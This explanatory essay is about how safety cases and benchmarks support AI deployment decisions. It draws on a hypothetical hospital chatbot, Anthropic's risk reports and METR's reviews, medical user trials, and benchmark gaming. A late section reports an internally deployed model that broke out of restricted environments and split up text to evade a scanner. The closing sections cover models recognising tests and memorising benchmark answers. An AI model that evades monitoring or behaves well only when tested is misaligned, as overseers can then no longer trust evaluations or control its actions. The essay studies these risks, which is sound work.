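Suppose the hospital group has reworded its urgent referrals after six of 40 patients misunderstood them, and wants to open the chatbot to all discharged patients in January. Its top claim is that the chatbot is acceptably safe for answering adults' questions about their medicines. The claim applies only to one fixed version of the model and the leaflets, to patients who write in English, and while a pharmacy telephone line stays open. The board will accept at most one missed emergency per 100 urgent messages and wants to hear of any miss within a day.

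| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot tells patients with urgent symptoms to get help | It referred all 300 urgent test cases | The test cases resemble the messages that patients will send |
| Patients understand the referral | In interviews, 98 of 100 recent patients correctly explained what they would do | Patients who are ill at home read as carefully as patients in an interview |
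| Routine answers agree with the leaflets | Pharmacists found no serious errors in 500 answers | The leaflets are correct |
| Staff will learn of a missed emergency within a day | A pharmacist read every urgent referral daily during a two-week trial and found no missed emergencies | The pharmacist will have time to keep doing this |

The argument is weakest in the last row. The pharmacist reads only the conversations in which the chatbot told someone to get urgent help, so even a perfect review would not find the emergencies the chatbot missed. The clean trial is therefore no evidence for the sub-claim.

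The group could have the pharmacist read a random sample of the other conversations, but a small sample would probably miss rare emergencies. If four of 2,000 weekly conversations without a referral contain a missed emergency, a sample of 100 has only about a 19% chance of including any of them. The group would probably do better to check each morning which chatbot users had arrived at its emergency departments, and read what the chatbot had told them. This check would miss patients who go elsewhere or stay at home, so the group would also have to promise the board less than it does now.

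All four results were good, so a reviewer who saw only the results would have missed the mistake. A reviewer who can compare the evidence with the claim it is meant to support can spot the mistake without knowing anything about language models.

### Why a test result needs assumptions

The other rows also depend on more than their evidence. A program containing only a table of the 300 urgent test cases, with a correct reply to each, would refer all 300 but be useless to the next patient. A model that recognised test cases and took care only with those would get the same perfect result.

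Nobody is selling the hospital either of these. But an evaluator who rules them out is relying on beliefs about how developers build and train models, and the 300 results contribute little to those beliefs. If the beliefs come from watching models in other tests, interpreting those tests requires the same kind of assumption.

In a safety case, the author can make "the chatbot treats test cases like real messages" a separate sub-claim and look for evidence for it. For example, the group could slip new, unlabelled test cases in among real messages during a shadow period. The author still has to stop somewhere and rely on assumptions, but the safety case helps people who disagree about the conclusion find out which assumption they disagree about. One board member may doubt that the test cases are realistic, while another doubts that patients will read the referral. More testing of the chatbot's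 replies would help only with the first doubt.

The author can still only write down assumptions they have thought of. Whoever wrote the last row of the table worried about the pharmacist's time and overlooked the more serious problem, so the method depends heavily on who reads the argument.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

In August 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than those that existed at the time, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. That November, it worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI on its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which is for developers who want to show that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. AISI researchers have also sketched a control argument, and in February 2025 AISI presented papers on using safety cases to implement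 developers' safety frameworks.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think much of this work has adopted the name but too little of the method. In the cyber template, for instance, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

Their main criticism is that AI researchers tend to write the argument at the end, when a model is ready for release, so it amounts to saying that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are one part of that argument. An equivalent case for an AI model would start with the choice of training data and continue until the developer retires the model.

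This criticism is fair to developers but harder on their customers. The hospital group had no say in the model's training and may never learn much about it. The group can make some design decisions, such as restricting the chatbot to the leaflets, but otherwise it has to rely on testing or on what the vendor tells it.

A safety case also has to keep up with changes in the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the traditional method relies on stable designs and known failure modes, but an AI system's behaviour varies with its prompts, and its risks shift with further training, new tools or a new setting. The paper proposes reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence that a team can maintain as the system changes.

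The hospital's table suggests how this could work. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in March, the group can no longer rely on its evidence about referrals and routine answers, because both results came from the old model. The interviews may still count if the wording of the referral hasn't changed. The group can therefore rerun two tests instead of the whole evaluation. With only a list of past results, it would have to guess which ones still applied.

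### Developers' risk reports

Anthropic publishes arguments of this kind about its own models. In a pilot released in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each reviewed the pilot. Fuller reports followed in February and August 2026. They accompany the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as a voluntary framework and which reached version 3.4 in July.

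The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims about the danger that models might pursue harmful aims of their own. Claim 3 is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Its four sub-claims judge this likelihood separately, each from different evidence. Such misalignment is "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and also based on the company's assessment of the current ones. It is "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training, and also based on a review of how Anthropic trained the current models.

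Four moderately reassuring findings can together be strongly reassuring, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose someone gives misalignment a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then gets two reassuring findings. Each is four times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the findings are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, a chance of about 1.5%. If both depend on the model not realising that it is being tested, the second may add nothing, which leaves the odds at 1 to 16, or about 6%. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, so readers know which assumption to question.

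Anthropic also chooses what it has to prove. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to Anthropic, its models may give threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The August report has a section on the change, so a careful reader can object to it, unlike someone who hears only that the models are below the threshold.

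### What an outside reviewer disputed

In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate.

Much of the dispute was about a survey on how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and a problematic framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating it completely, which could contribute to the same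 danger.

If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR then updated its review to account for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

If Anthropic had published only a verdict of "very low risk", a reviewer who agreed with it would have had nothing to correct. Correcting the methods matters for later models, because a company that keeps using a weak survey will at some point use it on a dangerous model.

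Reviewers of the August report had access to very different amounts of information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. A reviewer who sees only the report can catch a bad inference but will usually miss an omitted fact. Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

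### Nimrod and "paper safety"

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing 14 people. The fire most probably started because fuel leaked or overflowed onto a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence had ordered a safety case for the Nimrod, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on it. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

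According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hot pipe was one of them. BAE then gave its customer the impression that the task was complete. The ministry's project team later rated the pipe "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

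The documents recorded the hazard as unresolved, so a close reader could have found the gap. The people responsible for checking the documents did not do so properly, partly because of how they were written. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases as long, obscure and repetitive, and recalls argument diagrams that were yards long. Consultants who had never seen an aircraft of the type often wrote the safety cases, and auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance.

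Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. The inquiry recommended that the ministry keep them, shorten them and write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It also recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would set out to manage risks instead of assuming the aircraft is safe.

For the hospital group, this advice means that the pharmacists who answer the telephone line should help write the argument, and the vendor should not write it alone. The advice fits AI developers less well. Anthropic's risk reports are home-grown, and their titles and claims are about the level of risk, much as the inquiry wanted. But Anthropic is the manufacturer, like BAE Systems and unlike the air force, so its staff bring expertise to the reports but not distance from the product.

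### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than careless readers. She began studying them while advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, after many people had proposed them as the remedy, and set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Leveson (2014) summarised those objections on a mailing list for safety engineers, in a thread called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*.

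Leveson's central objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so, and a reviewer who reads the argument is open to the same bias. In a later message, she adds that people who follow a required process avoid this problem because they don't choose what to show the regulator.

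METR's findings about the February report are consistent with this worry. Anthropic could have counted the missing survey response as missing or followed it up, but it counted the response in a way that favoured its own conclusion. Confirmation bias would produce this kind of mistake, though one mistake proves little about motive.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. They say some other criticisms are based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. This premise is closer to the truth in AI, as Habli, Feakins and Morgan argue.

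Peter Wilkinson helped to develop Britain's offshore safety regime and was the main designer of Australia's regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he replies that the remedy for bias is rigorous challenge by a regulator. He also thinks Leveson relies too much on Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed model. Prescriptive rules have a similar problem of proof, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe.

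Leveson doubts that most countries could afford such regulators. By her figures, Norway had about 100 highly educated staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, or about one per installation, while US agencies together had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one for every 58. A regulator would also need experts in every type of argument an applicant might choose. This objection is especially strong for AI, where the methods are newer and experts can earn far more at the companies. METR provides some of the challenge Wilkinson has in mind, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model.

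Safety cases can also contain fixed requirements. Britain adopted both prescriptive rules and safety cases offshore after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, on the recommendation of the judge who led the inquiry. Tracy White, a practitioner who answered Leveson on the mailing list, expects familiar standards to reappear inside safety cases, but the author must explain why they are sufficient for the project. A health regulator could likewise require a privacy test and a security scan for every chatbot, which would limit what an author can leave out, and still require an argument for the rest.

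A precaution that takes less work is to have someone argue the other side. Some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are a reason not to rely on a risk case alone, but they hardly count against giving one sceptical pharmacist two days to argue that the chatbot should not launch.

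Neither side can settle the dispute with accident figures. Leveson notes that civil aviation, which follows prescriptive rules, has one of the best safety records. Wilkinson replies that Leveson gives no source for her claim that offshore industries with safety cases have had more accidents. Both accept that there are few rigorous studies. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules improved the identification and control of hazards, partly because some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. It also found mixed views about safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

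### Comparing two arguments

Suppose a second hospital group writes a safety case for a rival chatbot. The case covers children, uses nurses to mark the answers and can't rely on a telephone line as a fallback. Even if both arguments are sound, a third hospital that wants to buy the safer product won't know which to choose.

Templates like those of Lee and colleagues would help, because a buyer could compare the two arguments and see, for example, that only one has evidence about whether patients understand a referral. But the more a template prescribes, the more it resembles a checklist. For this reason, Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal to turn safety arguments into hard standards.

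Another option is to attach a number to each argument. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge an argument by whether its logic is sound, how probable its claims are, how well it survives deliberate challenge, and what risks remain. Barrett and colleagues apply the same approach to advanced AI and estimate the probability that the lowest claims in the tree are true.

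The probability calculated for a top claim is easy to misread because it falls as the author states more assumptions. If the claim needs four independent sub-claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the author spells out six more assumptions, each also 95% likely, the result drops to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, even though the argument depended on those assumptions all along. A buyer who ranked products by this number would reward authors for leaving assumptions out.

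Having one outside team write about several companies avoids part of the difficulty. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) piloted an assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Hospitals could do something similar on a smaller scale. If the two groups ran each other's urgent cases and had the same pharmacists mark both sets of answers, a buyer could compare the chatbots on that sub-claim, even though the rest of the two arguments differed.

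## Whether deployment context changes the verdict

A buyer who can't compare two products' safety arguments may rely on a test used on both. AI systems perform better in some settings than in others, and people disagree about whether a shared test predicts performance in a particular use well enough for the decision being made.

Suppose chatbot A scores 90% on a common pharmacology test and chatbot B scores 80%, but with a hospital's own patients A gives a usable answer only 60% of the time and B 50%. The test ranked the two correctly but overstated the performance of each by 30 points. A buyer who has already decided to get one of them, at similar prices, needs only the ranking. A board deciding whether to open any chatbot to patients needs to know how well the chatbots perform with those patients, so the test would mislead it. If A costs twice as much as B, the buyer also needs to know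 how much better A is, which a test can get wrong even when the ranking is right.

There is much more evidence on whether deployment context changes how well AI systems perform than on whether it changes how they rank. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a position paper, points out that researchers rarely check benchmark scores against the deployment outcomes they are supposed to represent.

### Adding the user's circumstances

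Many benchmark questions leave out facts that would change the best answer. For example, coffee may be fine for most people but bad for someone with high blood pressure. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 3,580 questions from five datasets used to compare language models. About 76% were open-ended, 19% were subjective and 18% lacked essential information, with some questions in more than one group. Three language models all classified 1,881 of the questions as needing more context.

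The researchers had models write that context as follow-up questions with answers, such as whether the user has hypertension. Judges then compared answers from two models under three conditions: without the context, with the context shown only to the judges, and with the context shown to both judges and models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, and the rest were ties.

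| Models compared | Judges | No context | Judges only | Judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | Language models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | Language models | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | Language models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

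Without context about the user, human judges preferred Gemini to GPT-4o and Jamba to Gemma. Giving the context only to the judges hardly changed these preferences. The preferences reversed when the models also had the context and could write new answers, probably because GPT-4o and Gemma adapted better to the user.

By contrast, the language models that served as judges reversed their preference in the same two pairs when given the context, even though the answers were unchanged. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that these judges check explicitly whether an answer meets each stated circumstance, which magnifies small differences. If an organisation relies on automatic grading, context may therefore change the verdict more than its users would notice.

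The order within each pair was also easy to reverse, because the two models were neighbors on a public leaderboard, such as third and fourth place. The human judges saw only 100 questions per pair, and some questions produced no majority. GPT-4o's results correspond to 33 wins and 40 losses without context, a gap that could easily be chance, and 48 wins and 30 losses with context, which is at the edge of statistical significance. The human data are decent evidence that context can separate two models that looked about equal, but weak evidence that it can overturn a clear lead.

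Supporters of common tests can accept all of this, because both models in the study received the same context, and a fixed benchmark could include it. Human judges also agreed with one another three to nine percentage points more often when they had the context. The results are therefore as much a reason to add context to common tests as an argument against using them.

A hospital would still need to check whether the benchmark's circumstances resemble those of its patients. When the researchers had a model rate GPT-4o's default answers for different kinds of user, the answers seemed to suit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged people best. This finding is tentative because human ratings agreed with the model's only weakly to moderately, with correlations from 0.28 for income to 0.65 for age.

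### Capable models and the people who use them

The best-known evidence that context matters comes from a randomised trial at the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to imagine themselves in, such as being a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. For each of the ten scenarios, three doctors had agreed on the right course of action and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

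The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a condition, with the control group's odds of naming one 1.76 times as high.

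In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. The user's opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users also had trouble picking out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

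The trial is less informative about rankings because it had only three models, but it suggests that one model's lead over another can shrink when people use them. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 48.8%, a gap of 16 points. The published test statistics imply that each group of users scored within about two points of the control group, so the groups can't have differed from one another by more than about four points, and a buyer would have gained little by paying extra for GPT-4o's lead.

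The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark based on medical licensing exams. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard to diagnose.

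The result for simulated patients is a problem for tailored evaluations too, since many rely on simulated users to save money. For example, the hospital group could not have learned from its 300 scripted emergencies that some patients misunderstood the referral.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar gap outside medicine. People worked on 396 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark in conversation with one of two models. Across 7,336 conversations, a model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it. Training a simulated user on some of these conversations raised its correlation with real users by more than 20 points on questions it had not seen. Simulated users may therefore become a reasonable substitute for real ones, but training them requires conversations with real users first.

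### Later medical studies

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but did not know whether users would benefit. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told the University of Oxford (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. A similarly designed trial, listed by the registry site Syfrah, is meant to compare lay people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with others using a search engine.

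Some later results are more favourable. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial of 68 students in which those with access to a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In October 2026, *The Lancet* published a study of 98 patients at a Boston clinic who talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watching the conversations never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded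 the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

These studies differ from the Oxford trial in their users and settings as well as in the age of their models. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a sensible suggestion. In Boston, doctors received the transcript, so patients did not have to decide alone what to do with the advice. The different results fit the view that the user and the setting matter a great deal, but newer models could also explain them. Researchers would have to give the same current model to lay people and to medical students to separate these explanations.

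The verdict can also depend on who judges the answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness. The lay people liked all three about equally. The sample is tiny, but a hospital that chose a chatbot by patient satisfaction could easily miss a difference its doctors would consider important.

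### Singapore's pilot with working applications

In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. IMDA says the pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI. Under the rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the whole application rather than only the underlying model.

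The foundation gives two reasons why testing the model isn't enough. Applications are more complex because they connect a model to existing data and processes that can also fail. They also differ in how much error people can accept. A hospital may tolerate far fewer invented facts than a company using the same technology for a staff helpdesk.

This second reason matters even if a common test predicts performance perfectly. If a system makes something up in 2% of its answers in every setting, the helpdesk might accept it and the hospital reject it. Context would then change the verdict without changing the level or the ranking. The hospital can apply its own threshold to the common score, which takes much less work than a new evaluation.

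*Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) reports that one of the pilot's main lessons was that testing applications is very different from testing models. Another, according to Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This is useful testimony from practitioners in ten industries. But the pilot's rules did not require anyone to compare an application's results with its model's benchmark scores, so the pilot can't show how often a buyer who relied on those scores would have chosen badly.

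### Correlations across benchmarks

The best statistical argument for common tests is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

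If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 means that two models picked at random will come out in the same order on both benchmarks about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But buyers usually choose among a few recent models of similar quality, and those are the most likely to rank differently on the two benchmarks.

Epoch AI warns that differences in the models' ages inflate some of these correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would rank those two correctly. Correlations may be weaker between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

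In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much smaller component mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Models that rank high on it tend to be good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This second component is only borderline significant, though it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

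The large component has two possible explanations, with different implications for buyers. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, in which case a common test should predict performance even in unusual deployments. Or developers may train many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. A common test would then predict performance well only on tasks developers had worked on, which may not include answering vague messages from worried patients in a minority language. The Epoch AI analysis treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the second explanation.

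These correlations are between tests of models working without people. ChatBench took its questions from a standard benchmark, yet the benchmark's results did not predict the results when people worked with the models. A high correlation between two tests is therefore weak evidence that either one predicts results at work.

### Predicting results in the field

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, and the gains were smaller for agentic work with tools than for analytical tasks. Merali related productivity to the models' training compute and release dates, not to any benchmark. Benchmark scores would probably have predicted the overall trend, since newer models tend to score higher on common tests. But an improvement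 of 8% a year is less than 1% a month, so the trend is little help to a buyer comparing two models released in the same month.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a much stronger prediction, using a model trained to predict when users of a chat product would react to an answer with "Love". This model scored ten new versions of the product's language model on a fixed set of prompts, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the reaction rate during live tests. A fixed test can therefore predict field results very well, but this one was tailored to a single deployment because it was built from the reactions of that product's own users. The paper also reports that some other user signals were harder to predict, and people may love an answer that is wrong.

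Tests that developers build for their own product can still miss problems that appear in live use. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how developers replaced two models in a coding assistant with one. In tests before release, the new model completed 82.3% of multi-line passages correctly, compared with 75.9% for one of the old models. But when the developers tried it on randomly chosen users, the amount of suggested code still in place after 30 seconds was 13% lower than with the old pair. In another live experiment, where they also changed how the editor requested and displayed suggestions, the difference shrank to 3%, which was within the margin of error.

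This case shows that users can reach a different verdict on the same model when the software around it changes. Tests of the model alone will miss this, whether they are standard or tailored. The case is not clear evidence that the pre-release tests failed to predict users' verdict, because those tests compared the new model with only one of the two models it replaced.

### Behaviour that appears only after release

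An evaluator from outside the AI field argued in 2026 that scores and safety verdicts obtained in isolation poorly predict how models will behave once people use them. The main safety example was a new model that OpenAI had tested and then deployed internally. During long tasks, the model broke out of restricted environments and split up text to get it past a scanner. The earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour. Some actions were alarming only in combination, so checking each one separately would have missed the problem. OpenAI's researchers concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

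The example shows that tests can miss serious problems, but not how often they do. People write about the models that surprised their developers, and nobody has counted the ones that behaved as the tests predicted. Most tailored evaluations can miss such problems too. Once a hospital group has written its 300 urgent cases, they are as fixed as any benchmark and may miss what happens in the third week of use. The example therefore supports longer tests and monitoring after launch more than it supports replacing common tests with local ones. The evaluator reached a similar conclusion, and proposed keeping benchmarks and randomised trials while adding methods such as in-depth interviews with users.

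A ranking is of limited use for rare and serious failures, because the safest of five models may still be too dangerous to deploy. To find out whether it is, a board needs an estimate of how often that model fails in the board's own setting.

### A study that could settle the question

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to score the same systems on common tests and then follow them in several deployments. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a suitable measure called predictive validity, which is the correlation between how systems rank on the data used to evaluate them and how they rank on new data. Researchers would use field results as the new data and calculate the correlation separately for each deployment.

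The study would need many systems. With eight, even a rank correlation of 0.7 would not be statistically significant, while with 20, a correlation of about 0.45 would be. The systems should come from the same few months, because including old ones would make any test look good. Researchers would decide in advance which outcomes to measure and randomly assign users in places such as a hospital, a school, a bank and a law firm to different systems.

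The answer could depend on which outcomes the study measures. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues) distinguishes four levels: whether the model behaves as intended, whether people use the product, whether it changes what they think or do, and whether their lives improve. Common tests probably predict the first level best. The Oxford trial suggests that the study should measure outcomes up to at least the third level, for example by recording whether patients with urgent symptoms sought help.

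Each deployment would also need a tailored test before launch. Without one, the study could show that common tests predict poorly, but not that tailored tests predict better. If common tests ranked the systems almost as well as tailored tests in all four settings, buyers could use the common scores to choose a system and use local testing only to check whether that system is good enough. If tailored tests predicted much better in the hospital but not in the bank, hospitals but not banks would have a reason to pay for them.

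Testing twenty systems in four workplaces would be expensive, and no hospital would give patients a chatbot it had reason to think unsafe. It would be cheaper to start by building on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), the programme that followed Singapore's pilot and still connects deployers with outside testers. If each deployer tried several models in its application and recorded their scores on common tests alongside the results, the data would accumulate across organisations. The models would soon be out of date, but a record of which tests had predicted results in hospitals would still help a hospital choose among newer models.

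## Whether fixed or flexible evaluations are easier to game

Both fixed and flexible evaluations can be gamed, meaning that someone improves the result without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. Developers are best placed to game a fixed test because they train the model. A common test that predicts hospital results this year, for example, may stop predicting them once vendors train for it. With a flexible evaluation, the people who design and run it have the most opportunity, and a hospital's own test may suit its favourite chatbot.

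### Training for a known test

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once officials use them for control. A benchmark score tracks ability as long as the easiest way to raise it is to build a better model. When sales depend on the score, developers look for easier ways to raise it. The same worry came up in the dispute over perplexity limits.

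In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's score on a test improves when it trains on similar data. They trained versions of a language model on a fixed budget, but varied how much of the data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, where a language model picks the better of two answers. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data, but performance on other tasks improved little.

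The same thing can happen when developers tune a model's harness rather than the model itself. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) examined software that does this tuning automatically. One such optimiser, GEPA, made strong gains on the original tasks, but its changes helped little or did harm on new ones.

### Leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident because developers collect training text from the web, where public tests are posted. *CleanScore* (2026) estimated how much models benefit from having a test in its published form, using data on 74 copies of a small model that researchers had trained under known conditions. The estimated advantage was 0.187 when the test itself had leaked into training. It was close to zero (−0.012) when the models had trained only on practice questions intended for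 training.

Nobody outside the company knows what a commercial model was trained on, so researchers have to look for signs that it has memorized the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's software repairs. All three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI had already become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from later release notes.

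OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Much of the rise may reflect real progress, but when models get close to the maximum score on a public test within a year, developers have little time to use it and outsiders have little time to check it.

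Contamination does not seem to distort every benchmark, however. *GIM* (2026) compared the results of 47 model configurations on public and private questions. The two sets gave almost the same ability estimates, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public questions. GIM was new, so developers had little time to train on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which covers older tests, found no statistically significant difference between models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading developers publicize and on benchmarks they don't. This is evidence against large, selective gaming, though this comparison would not detect gaming by developers who train for both kinds.

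### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that has it can behave well in the test and differently in real use, even if it has never seen the questions. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

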